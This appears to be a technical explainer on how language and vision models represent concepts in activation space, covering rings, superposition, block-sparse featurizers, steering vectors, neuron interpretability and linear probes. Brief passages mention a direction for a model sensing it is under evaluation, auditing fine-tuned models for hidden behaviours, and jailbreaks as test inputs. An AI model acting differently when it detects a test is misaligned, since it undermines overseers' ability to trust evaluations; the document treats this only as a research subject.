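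Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", shifted them about as much. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When the model completed sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the ring made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model did represent the time of day, but outside the ring.

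The same experiments provide evidence on both parts of the linear representation hypothesis. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved activations towards the centre of the ring. When a sentence favoured neither day, their average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the day was certain. This fits the idea that intensity is represented by scaling. The evidence fits composition as addition less well, because an equal mixture of Monday and Tuesday should lie halfway between them, at about 90% of the full radius, but the activations stayed close to one day's spoke or the other's.

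On the ideal ring, an uncertain Monday would score between 0.73 and 0.79, below the threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would include it and still exclude a definite Tuesday. The threshold therefore determines whether the region represents "Monday" or only "definitely Monday".

Activations from ordinary text are harder to divide. Gupta and colleagues took web-page excerpts that ended in a weekday and found that activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When they substituted each of the other days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven, the scatter fell to 0.23. A threshold of 0.8 leaves a margin of only about 0.2 on either side, so a fixed cut-off within the plane of the ring would misclassify many ordinary sentences. A classifier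 that uses the whole activation could do better, because other dimensions contain information about the context.

The results fit seven separate states arranged in a circle better than a continuous ring. However, the variable studied has only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous variables such as colour to later work. They also caution that low sensitivity to small changes, which they use as one sign of a genuine state, may not be reliable.

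### Rings from correlated data

A ring can form even when a network stores only linear features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, March 2026) demonstrated this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. The network compressed these 10,000 yes-or-no values into as few as 200 numbers, or 1,000 in the experiment on months. Its encoder was linear, so each word had one direction and the activation was the sum of the directions of the words present.

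The twelve months nevertheless formed a circle. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the network gave words that occur together overlapping directions. Overlap is usually a nuisance, because the presence of one word looks like weak evidence for another. Here it helped. The reconstructed value of word i is

ReLU( |wᵢ|²·fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ ),

where f is 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the sum runs over all the other words, b is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. "December" overlaps with "Christmas", so its presence adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which is often correct. If a passage mentions every month, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, because the months point in all directions around the circle.

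The circle saved space. As Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months moved towards separate directions at right angles and the circle disappeared. Weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights, favoured overlapping arrangements because they need smaller weights in total. A linear decoder could still recover the individual months from the circle, explaining 98% of the variance.

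A circle on a plot is weak evidence that a network has a cyclic variable. The circle could also come from twelve yes-or-no features arranged by which words occur together. Prieto and colleagues call such yes-or-no features presence-coding, and contrast them with value-coding features, in which a direction encodes a number such as a latitude.

They trained another network to judge the relative positions of American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not explain any structure, yet two linear classifiers recovered the map, including cities they had not been trained on. The network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept only the two map coordinates from each city's vector, and to 22.4% when they removed those coordinates instead, so the network was computing with the map. Its representation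 of position was two-dimensional, and each dimension was linear.

The weekday results for Llama look more like the months than the map, since the points between days had no effect on the predicted hour. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether co-occurrence had produced the ring, but they cite work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

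A spiral adds an axis to a ring, so it can represent a number's size by height and its last digit by the position around the axis. The numbers 7 and 17 would then have the same position around the axis but different heights. If a model adds numbers this way, rotating an activation around the axis should change the last digit of its answer, and moving the activation along the axis should change the answer's size. Finding the spiral in a plot does not establish either effect.

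### Blocks of several dimensions

If some features need several dimensions, a search method can look for subspaces from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does this with block-sparse featurizers, developed at Goodfire. Like a sparse autoencoder, a block-sparse featurizer rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned parts, but each part is a point in a small subspace instead of a multiple of one vector.

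The method groups its learned vectors into blocks of, say, three. For each activation, it calculates three coordinates per block and measures the length of the vector they form. In the simplest versions, it then rebuilds the activation using only a fixed number of blocks, those with the greatest lengths. Training adjusts the learned vectors until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The length then indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which variety of it. For one block in the vision model DINOv3, different positions correspond to the bottom, middle and top of an arch.

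Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations, made by adding together points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The three versions of the method recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder, which split the shapes among several vectors.

The true features in real activations are unknown, so the researchers compared how many bits each method needed to describe the activations to a given accuracy. Some of those bits specify which components are active. Choosing 8 blocks from 1,000 takes about 64 bits, whereas choosing 24 separate vectors from 3,000 takes about 198. Larger blocks reduce this number but require more coordinates, and a poor fit requires extra bits to describe the remaining error. For DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every setting tested, and blocks of two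 to four dimensions gave the shortest.

A block may not use all its dimensions. The researchers estimated how many each block used by calculating its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared spreads along its axes divided by the largest squared spread. Squared spreads of 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 3, while 4, 1 and 1 give 1.5. The average stable rank across DINOv3's blocks levelled off near 3, even when each block had 16 dimensions.

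The plain-language account *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, concludes that most concepts in vision models appear to be multidimensional. It reports that blocks have an average stable rank of 3 and rarely exceed 4. The average alone doesn't establish the conclusion, but if no block exceeded 4, at most a third could have a stable rank of 1. The step from blocks to concepts is weaker, because a block could combine several one-dimensional features that often occur together, much as the months did in the Wikipedia experiment. Fel, Kowal and Byun don't regard their estimate as final, and they suggest that the dimensions may reflect the three-dimensional scenes that images depict. The result could be different for language models.

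The method also changed the interpretation of a well-known finding. Researchers had identified neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each detect curves at a particular angle. The method found a single block that covers all the angles as one connected loop. Part of the block's activity goes round once as the curve makes a full turn. Another part goes round twice, so it is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which explains why some of the neurons respond at two opposite angles. In Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, changing the activity inside a block visibly changes the image. One block, for example, produces pretzels with different twists and knots. These changes are evidence that the model uses the blocks, in addition to the evidence about their geometry.

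### Clusters, convex regions and polytopes

A cluster is the set of activations within some distance r of a centre c, or {a : |a − c| < r}. Unlike a half-space, it has a far side, so a strong enough push in any direction leaves it. The difference may not show on ordinary data. Suppose a network assigns each activation to the nearest of several centres. An activation is closer to c than to another centre d when

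(c − d)·a > (|c|² − |d|²)/2,

which is a half-space. A linear classifier can therefore separate two clusters perfectly even if the network stops recognising either of them further out. Telling the shapes apart requires activations beyond the usual range, where a network may behave oddly for other reasons.

Convex regions include both shapes. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the average of two French activations should also count as French. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has argued for treating concepts as regions of a structured space, and Fel and colleagues cite several studies that report convex regions in neural networks. The weekday ring isn't convex, because its centre is the average of all seven days and corresponds to none of them, though the region for Monday alone could be. Convexity is a modest assumption, and researchers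 can test a candidate region for it, but it helps little in finding one because a convex region can have any number of sides.

Inputs that have many features at once are also a problem for any scheme that assigns an activation to a single region. Fel and colleagues found a related problem when they tested a method by Shafran and colleagues (2026) that describes an activation as a weighted average of regions. Two features together produce a sum that may not match any such average. The method recovered 38% of the variance in the artificial data, and 88% when Fel and colleagues added the regions' contributions instead of averaging them.

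ReLU neurons divide the space of activations into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Suppose the layer after the two-neuron example has a neuron that computes ReLU(0.6x + 0.8y − 1). Its output is zero on the origin's side of the French boundary and rises in proportion to the distance beyond it. A second neuron adds another line, and the two lines can divide the plane into as many as four pieces. Within each piece the same neurons are on, so the layer's output for an activation a is exactly A·a + c, where the matrix A and offset c are fixed. The same holds with more neurons and dimensions.

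Equal steps inside one polytope have equal effects, and the effect can change only at a boundary. Polytopes are therefore useful for describing what the rest of the network does with an activation, but they are less suitable as feature representations. Because 4,000 neurons have 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, French texts could be spread over an enormous number of polytopes, some of which might also contain English texts. The description is also at best approximate for many language models, because they use smooth functions instead of ReLU and their attention layers aren't piecewise linear. Llama's abrupt changes between weekdays resemble crossings from one polytope to another, but they don't show that exact polytopes exist.

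### Hewitt's steering vectors

The shapes in the survey mostly describe where activations fall on ordinary inputs. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead studied what a language model does when someone adds a vector. He used gradient descent to find vectors that made the desired responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities too much.

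In one experiment, a single direction steered a model towards four different tasks, with each of four vector lengths producing only one task. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment. If a vector's length represented a concept's intensity, a longer vector should have produced more of the same effect.

In the other, he found two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. When he added them, the model did neither task but a third, unrelated one. If composition worked as addition, the sum should have combined the two effects.

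A half-space can't account for the four lengths. If v is the vector, α its multiplier and w any direction, the score of the changed activation is

w·(a + αv) = w·a + α(w·v),

which can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same as α grows. Once a growing α has carried the activation into a half-space, increasing it further can't carry the activation out. Yet three of the four behaviours appeared at one length and gave way to another at a greater length. Only the behaviour at the greatest length could correspond to a half-space.

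A band, {a : t₁ < w·a < t₂}, describes this result better than a ray. Each task would occupy its own interval along the direction, as each token position has its own shell in the older recurrent networks. But a band extends without limit in every other direction, and Hewitt's experiment only followed the line along v, where a row of clusters or polytopes would give the same results. Researchers could distinguish a band from these by adding vectors at right angles to v and checking whether the behaviour persists.

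Bands can also arise when tasks with linear scores compete. Suppose a model performs whichever task has the highest score, and does nothing unusual if all the scores are negative. Let the scores for four tasks be α − 1, 2α − 3, 3α − 6 and 4α − 10. The model performs the first task when α is between 1 and 2, the second between 2 and 3, the third between 3 and 4, and the fourth above 4. Every score increases linearly with α, but the model performs each of the first three tasks only within a band.

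The same arithmetic can reproduce the unexpected sum. Suppose one vector adds 3 to the score for task A and 2 to the score for task C, while another adds 3 to task B and 2 to task C. Alone, the first vector makes the model perform A and the second makes it perform B. Together they add 3 to A, 3 to B and 4 to C, so the model performs C. The scores are linear, but neither vector is the direction of a single feature, because both also contribute to C. Hewitt's results don't establish that language models work this way, but they do rule out inferring from "this vector steers for A" that "this vector represents A, at any length and in any combination".

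Defenders of the hypothesis can object that the vectors are unnatural. An optimiser that searches for strange combinations may find some that the model never produces by itself, and these would reveal little about how it represents features. Vectors from the average difference between two sets of texts, or from a sparse autoencoder, might behave better.

Hewitt anticipates and rejects this objection. He sees no reason to call vectors computed from averages more natural than vectors found by gradient descent, since averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and the vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may be truly linear. He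 advises researchers to expect that a network may respond to any intervention in a complicated way, and to put their effort into evaluating the results.

One possible definition, suggested by Gupta and colleagues' work, is that a vector is natural for a given input if it moves the activation to a place that activations from ordinary text also reach. Naturalness would then depend on the vector's length and the starting activation as well as the vector's direction. A difference of averages would have to pass the same test as Hewitt's vectors, and it could be natural at one length but unnatural at twice that length.

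## Starting from single neurons

The simplest region to test is the set of activations on which one neuron fires, {a : aᵢ > t}, where aᵢ is the neuron's output and t is a threshold. This region is a half-space whose direction is a coordinate axis, so researchers don't have to search for the direction. A layer of 4,000 neurons gives 4,000 candidates, or 8,000 if its neurons can also take large negative values. Researchers studied networks this way from the early 2010s, largely abandoned the approach after 2020, and returned to it in 2026.

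The axes deserve special attention only in some layers. If someone rotated every activation in a transformer's residual stream and reversed the rotation in the weights that read from it, every coordinate would change but the model would give the same outputs. Inside a multi-layer perceptron, each coordinate passes separately through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, so the same rotation would change the outputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for its axes. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

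### Why the field gave up on neurons

A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. In 2020, Olah and colleagues published a circuit from the same network in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. One neuron in a small model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

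Two measurements from 2023 suggested that such neurons were typical. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only about 1.7% of the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

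By then the field had an explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues preferred a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. A network too small for this has to share its neurons among features, and the hypothesis describes how it could do so. If the hypothesis is right, looking at neurons one at a time will never separate the features, and researchers need another way to find the features' directions. Most turned to sparse autoencoders.

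### Three features in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how superposition works. Give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, and set negative scores to zero with ReLU.

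| Active features | Activation | Scores | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the other two scores should be zero but come out at −0.5. This error is called interference, and ReLU removes it. When two features are active at full strength, each lowers the other's score from 1 to 0.5. If features are either present or absent, a threshold of 0.25 still identifies the right pair. The threshold doesn't help if features vary in strength. With the first feature at 1 and the second at 0.5, the second's score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it goes undetected. When all three are active at full strength, they cancel out and every score is zero, as if none were active.

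The scheme therefore needs sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. If each of the three is independently active on half of all inputs, two or more will be active together half the time. If each is active on 1% of inputs, this happens about 3 times in 10,000.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn such arrangements through training. They trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Triangles like the one above appeared in other runs.

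If the plane's two axes are neurons, both are polysemantic. The first has a non-zero value for all three features, and the second is positive for one feature and negative for another. With only two neurons, the three features can't each have their own.

A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one with a neuron for every feature. They also wrote that it was very unclear how far their results from toy models would apply to real networks.

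### Storing a feature and reading it back

How many features a layer can hold depends on how the network reads them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (February 2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate two claims that people often treat as one. A layer stores features linearly if its activation a is the sum of a fixed vector wᵢ for each feature times that feature's strength zᵢ, as the linear representation hypothesis describes. A feature is linearly accessible if some probe vector pᵢ recovers its strength from the activation, so that pᵢ·a is within a small error ε of zᵢ. Lee and colleagues define linear representation with an inequality that tests for linear accessibility. A feature can fail this test even when the layer stores it as a direction.

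pᵢ·a is the sum of each zⱼ times pᵢ·wⱼ, so the probe for one feature must be nearly at right angles to the vectors of all the others. The stored vectors themselves don't have to be at right angles. Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are only 53 degrees apart. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy", so both features are perfectly accessible. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction that adds it.

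Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions d a layer needs for m features when at most k of them are active at once. If the decoder can be nonlinear, d needs to grow only as fast as k·log(m/k). This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal that is mostly zeros from few measurements. The decoder outputs the list of feature strengths with the smallest total among all those that would produce the activation. For linear probes, they proved that d must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and that growth proportional to k²·log m is enough.

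The required dimension d grows with the square of k because interference adds up across the active features. The total error from k active features stays below ε if each contributes less than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be at least about (k/ε)². An extra factor of log m is needed because even the pair with the most overlap must stay below ε/k.

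The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of probes, not only random directions. The table of all the products pᵢ·wⱼ must have values near 1 on its diagonal, but its rank is at most d. A theorem by Alon implies that such a table has a large entry off the diagonal. The same applies to the smaller table for any large subset of the features, so every such subset contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, which concerns the number of links in a network of points, then implies that some probe picks up substantial interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these push its score in the same direction, so its reading would be inaccurate on an input with those k features active.

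In both cases the width depends on the logarithm of m, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The required width grows faster with the number of features active at once. With a million features, going from 10 active to 100 multiplies the nonlinear requirement by 8 and the lower bound for linear probes by 40. The theorems leave out constant factors, so they don't give the capacity of any actual layer.

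The researchers also proved that adding an offset and a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each probe doesn't greatly increase capacity. A smaller example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), helps explain why this is consistent with the triangle, where ReLU removed all the interference from a single active feature. It stores two features in one dimension, as a number that the first increases and the second decreases. ReLU applied to the number recovers the first feature, and ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second, unless both are active. As the features get rarer, the share of variance that this decoder explains approaches 100%, while the best linear decoder stays at 50%. That share is an average over inputs, so rare collisions hardly affect it, but the theorem by Garg and colleagues covers every combination of k active features, including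 the rare ones that are hard to decode.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

These results make superposition possible in real networks. Polysemantic neurons seemed to be the evidence that it happens, but they can arise without it.

In the earlier loan example, both neurons were polysemantic because each carried part of both the postcode and income signals. But the layer's two features were at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so they didn't interfere with each other. Rotating the axes would have given each feature its own neuron. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by how much feature directions overlap and whether a decoder can recover the features, without reference to neurons.

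A neuron can also look mixed because it combines several inputs. For example, a network can multiply x and y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with one group of neurons approximating (x + y)² and another approximating (x − y)². Someone who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both and might think each of those neurons had two unrelated roles.

Cammarata gives another explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1. He attributes them to faults in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the result look even worse. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. He found that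 neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which split into several neurons in larger versions. If lack of space forced unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have contained more arbitrary mixtures instead.

Cammarata and Olah published only one circuit of this kind, in which a car feature spread into dog neurons. Cammarata says he has never seen another and knows of none published by anyone else. He now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later part of the network recovers the supposed hidden car from that combination of neurons.

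He explains much of the remaining polysemanticity as what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call the letters and the phrase unrelated. This is good evidence that some famous cases had been misjudged, but weaker evidence about networks in general, because he relies largely on his own judgement of what is interpretable.

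Superposition could also be common in one part of a network and rare in another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not among the neurons of the multi-layer perceptrons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved. She also points to a method that splits a network's weights into components, which found fewer active components in these layers than there are neurons. If she is right, the neurons could be readable even though the residual stream between them is not. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues still treated both the neurons and the connections between features as tangled.

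### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

Much of the new case for neurons depends on looking at their outputs. In models such as Llama and Qwen, a neuron in a multi-layer perceptron has two vectors of input weights, g and u, and one vector of output weights, w. For an incoming vector x, its activation is

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is near zero the neuron does almost nothing, and when it is large the second factor determines the strength and sign. The neuron then adds its activation times w to the residual stream. If the gate is 2 and u·x is −3, the activation is −6 and the neuron adds −6w.

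A neuron can therefore have two regions, one where its activation is strongly positive and one where it is strongly negative. Cammarata calls these its poles and counts their functions separately. Each pole is a half-space in the layer's own activation space, but it has a curved boundary in the residual stream that feeds the layer, because the activation is the product of two scores.

Since w is fixed, a neuron writes the same vector, apart from its strength, every time it fires with the same sign, but the inputs that trigger it can vary much more. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which fires on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An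 automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, a method for expressing an internal vector in words, to interpret neurons' outputs. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This answers another old objection to neurons, that a vector might change meaning from one layer to the next.

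The 1% describes a neuron's output at one moment, so it doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The John neuron is clean when measured by its output and polysemantic when measured by the inputs it responds to. A researcher asking why the model said "John" can use the neuron's output, but one testing whether a text is about religion can't rely on the neuron, because it also fires on password crackers. The region where it fires represents something like "the next word may be John", which is a property of the input, though not one most people would have thought to look for.

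### How many neurons have one job

Based on preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In smaller samples that he studied more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations.

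He warns that the exact share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as a single thing. One neuron fires most strongly on the *Titanic*, and its weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the same era. The set {a : aᵢ > t} is therefore a region for the *Titanic* when the threshold t is high, and for something like travel in the age of steam when t is lower. Some of the neuron's activations that seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat", which the audit tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

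Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small perceptrons, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

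Weak activations could still matter on a few rare texts even if the average loss is small. A small average loss also doesn't show that a neuron's strong activations have a single meaning, because a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could be silent nearly all the time. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped its activations into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that had by far the greatest effect. Some had more, including a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers say that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

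They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Detection: given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Simulation: after switching a neuron off, they replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, token by token. This recovered 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired.
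- Synthesis: from the description, a model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of these, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires and the model itself supplies the score. Detection against random text is easier, since random passages seldom mention any state and the description "American states" would therefore do well for the Colorado neuron. The 95% is thus weak evidence that a neuron is specific to its described concept. Synthesis shows that the description captures what makes the neuron fire most strongly, which may be only part of what it does.

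The 2023 scores and the new ones aren't directly comparable, because the models, tools and standards differ and the new tests concentrate on strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe. Goodfire published both Cammarata's essay and the study of Qwen3.6. It sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are readable. Shone and Dunlap did their work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and their results support part of the same case.

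The choice of texts matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the two Goodfire publications, argues that a theory of a network should be judged on unfamiliar inputs, since one reason to look inside a model is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen. The post suggests testing on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause erratic behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A neuron that looks like a *Titanic* neuron on ordinary web pages could do something else on a jailbreak, and no test on web pages would reveal it.

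### From neurons to behaviour

Some of the evidence for neurons came before the Goodfire essays. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons needed no more units than explanations built from sparse autoencoders. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an output, and found that about 100 neurons controlled whether a verb agreed with its subject. The result removed one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder before studying a model. However, subject-verb agreement is a narrow grammatical task, and most behaviour involves many more neurons.

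inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many more. The study used the same limit as Goodfire, a 2.9% rise in loss, and found the number of neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep for each token. As models got larger, the share of neurons they needed fell, for instance from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. The number they needed rose, because the total grew faster than the share fell.

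| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also corrects Goodfire's figure of 7.8%. Qwen3.6 has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left all its neurons on. If those are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss, so the neurons are still sparse by this measure.

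Some of the apparent cleanness may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked selective on the tokens the router sent them, but neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens. Grouping similar tokens makes any neuron's inputs look more uniform, so the sorting may cause part of the selectivity. inneratom-ai hadn't yet repeated this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It also hadn't tested the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

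Even a perfect description of every neuron wouldn't explain a complicated behaviour. At one description per second, reading about the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for one token would take more than three days. An explanation has to identify the few neurons that mattered for the behaviour and how they worked together. For facts, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model answer wrongly usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the computation was spread across many neurons but could still be interpreted.

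In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons on practical safety tasks. They chose neurons by what activated them and what they output, without training anything. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, and neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

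## Starting from labelled examples of a concept

Researchers who know which concept they want to find can start from labelled examples instead of relying on a neuron that happens to track it. They collect inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, choose a layer and a token position, and record the model's activations there. They then calculate a direction or subspace that separates the two groups and test it on inputs they did not use in the calculation.

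The number of examples varies widely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to derive a direction for being in a test. The two prompts in a pair set the same task, but one reads like an evaluation and the other like ordinary use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses, for each concept, 5,000 examples with it and 5,000 without it.

Testing on new inputs is essential because activations have so many dimensions. With 32 prompts and several thousand dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The 16-pair study therefore evaluated its direction on four other datasets and used a random direction as a baseline. New inputs from the same source aren't always enough. The classifier that confused professors with men would have passed a test on new biographies if every professor in them had also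 been a man.

### The difference of means

The simplest candidate is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it:

d = μ₁ − μ₀.

The score of a new activation a is d·a, and a common threshold is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

Consider again the two-dimensional layer that stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), with each feature either 0 or 1. If texts about cats are happy as often as other texts, happiness adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out. The difference is then (1, 0), which is exactly the vector for "cat". If 80% of the cat texts are happy but only 30% of the others, the difference is

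(1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4),

so adding it to an activation makes the text happier as well as more about cats. Matched pairs help to prevent this. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share.

An average can also hide variety within a concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fitted a separate vector to each image instead of one vector to a whole dataset. These vectors revealed sub-concepts, such as nearby and distant cars, and considerable overlap between cars, buses and trucks. A single vector for "car" blends the sub-concepts, and 50 to 100 training images were enough for the smaller ones to disappear.

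Researchers can check how cleanly their examples separate before they rely on the difference. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, calculated the ratio

|μ₁ − μ₀|² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it).

Across 38 datasets and six models, this ratio correlated with how strongly the vector steered the model (correlation 0.76). In artificial data with a known feature direction, it also correlated with how closely the difference of means matched that direction (rank correlation 0.91). A low ratio is therefore a reason to look for better examples, though the results don't show that improving the ratio would improve steering.

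### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·a + b and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive. Researchers usually fit it by logistic regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·a + b))) + λ|w|²,

where y is 1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the rest. The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

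Unlike the difference of means, a probe takes into account how much activations vary within each group. The Fisher discriminant, an older method that needs no gradual training, shows this in one formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

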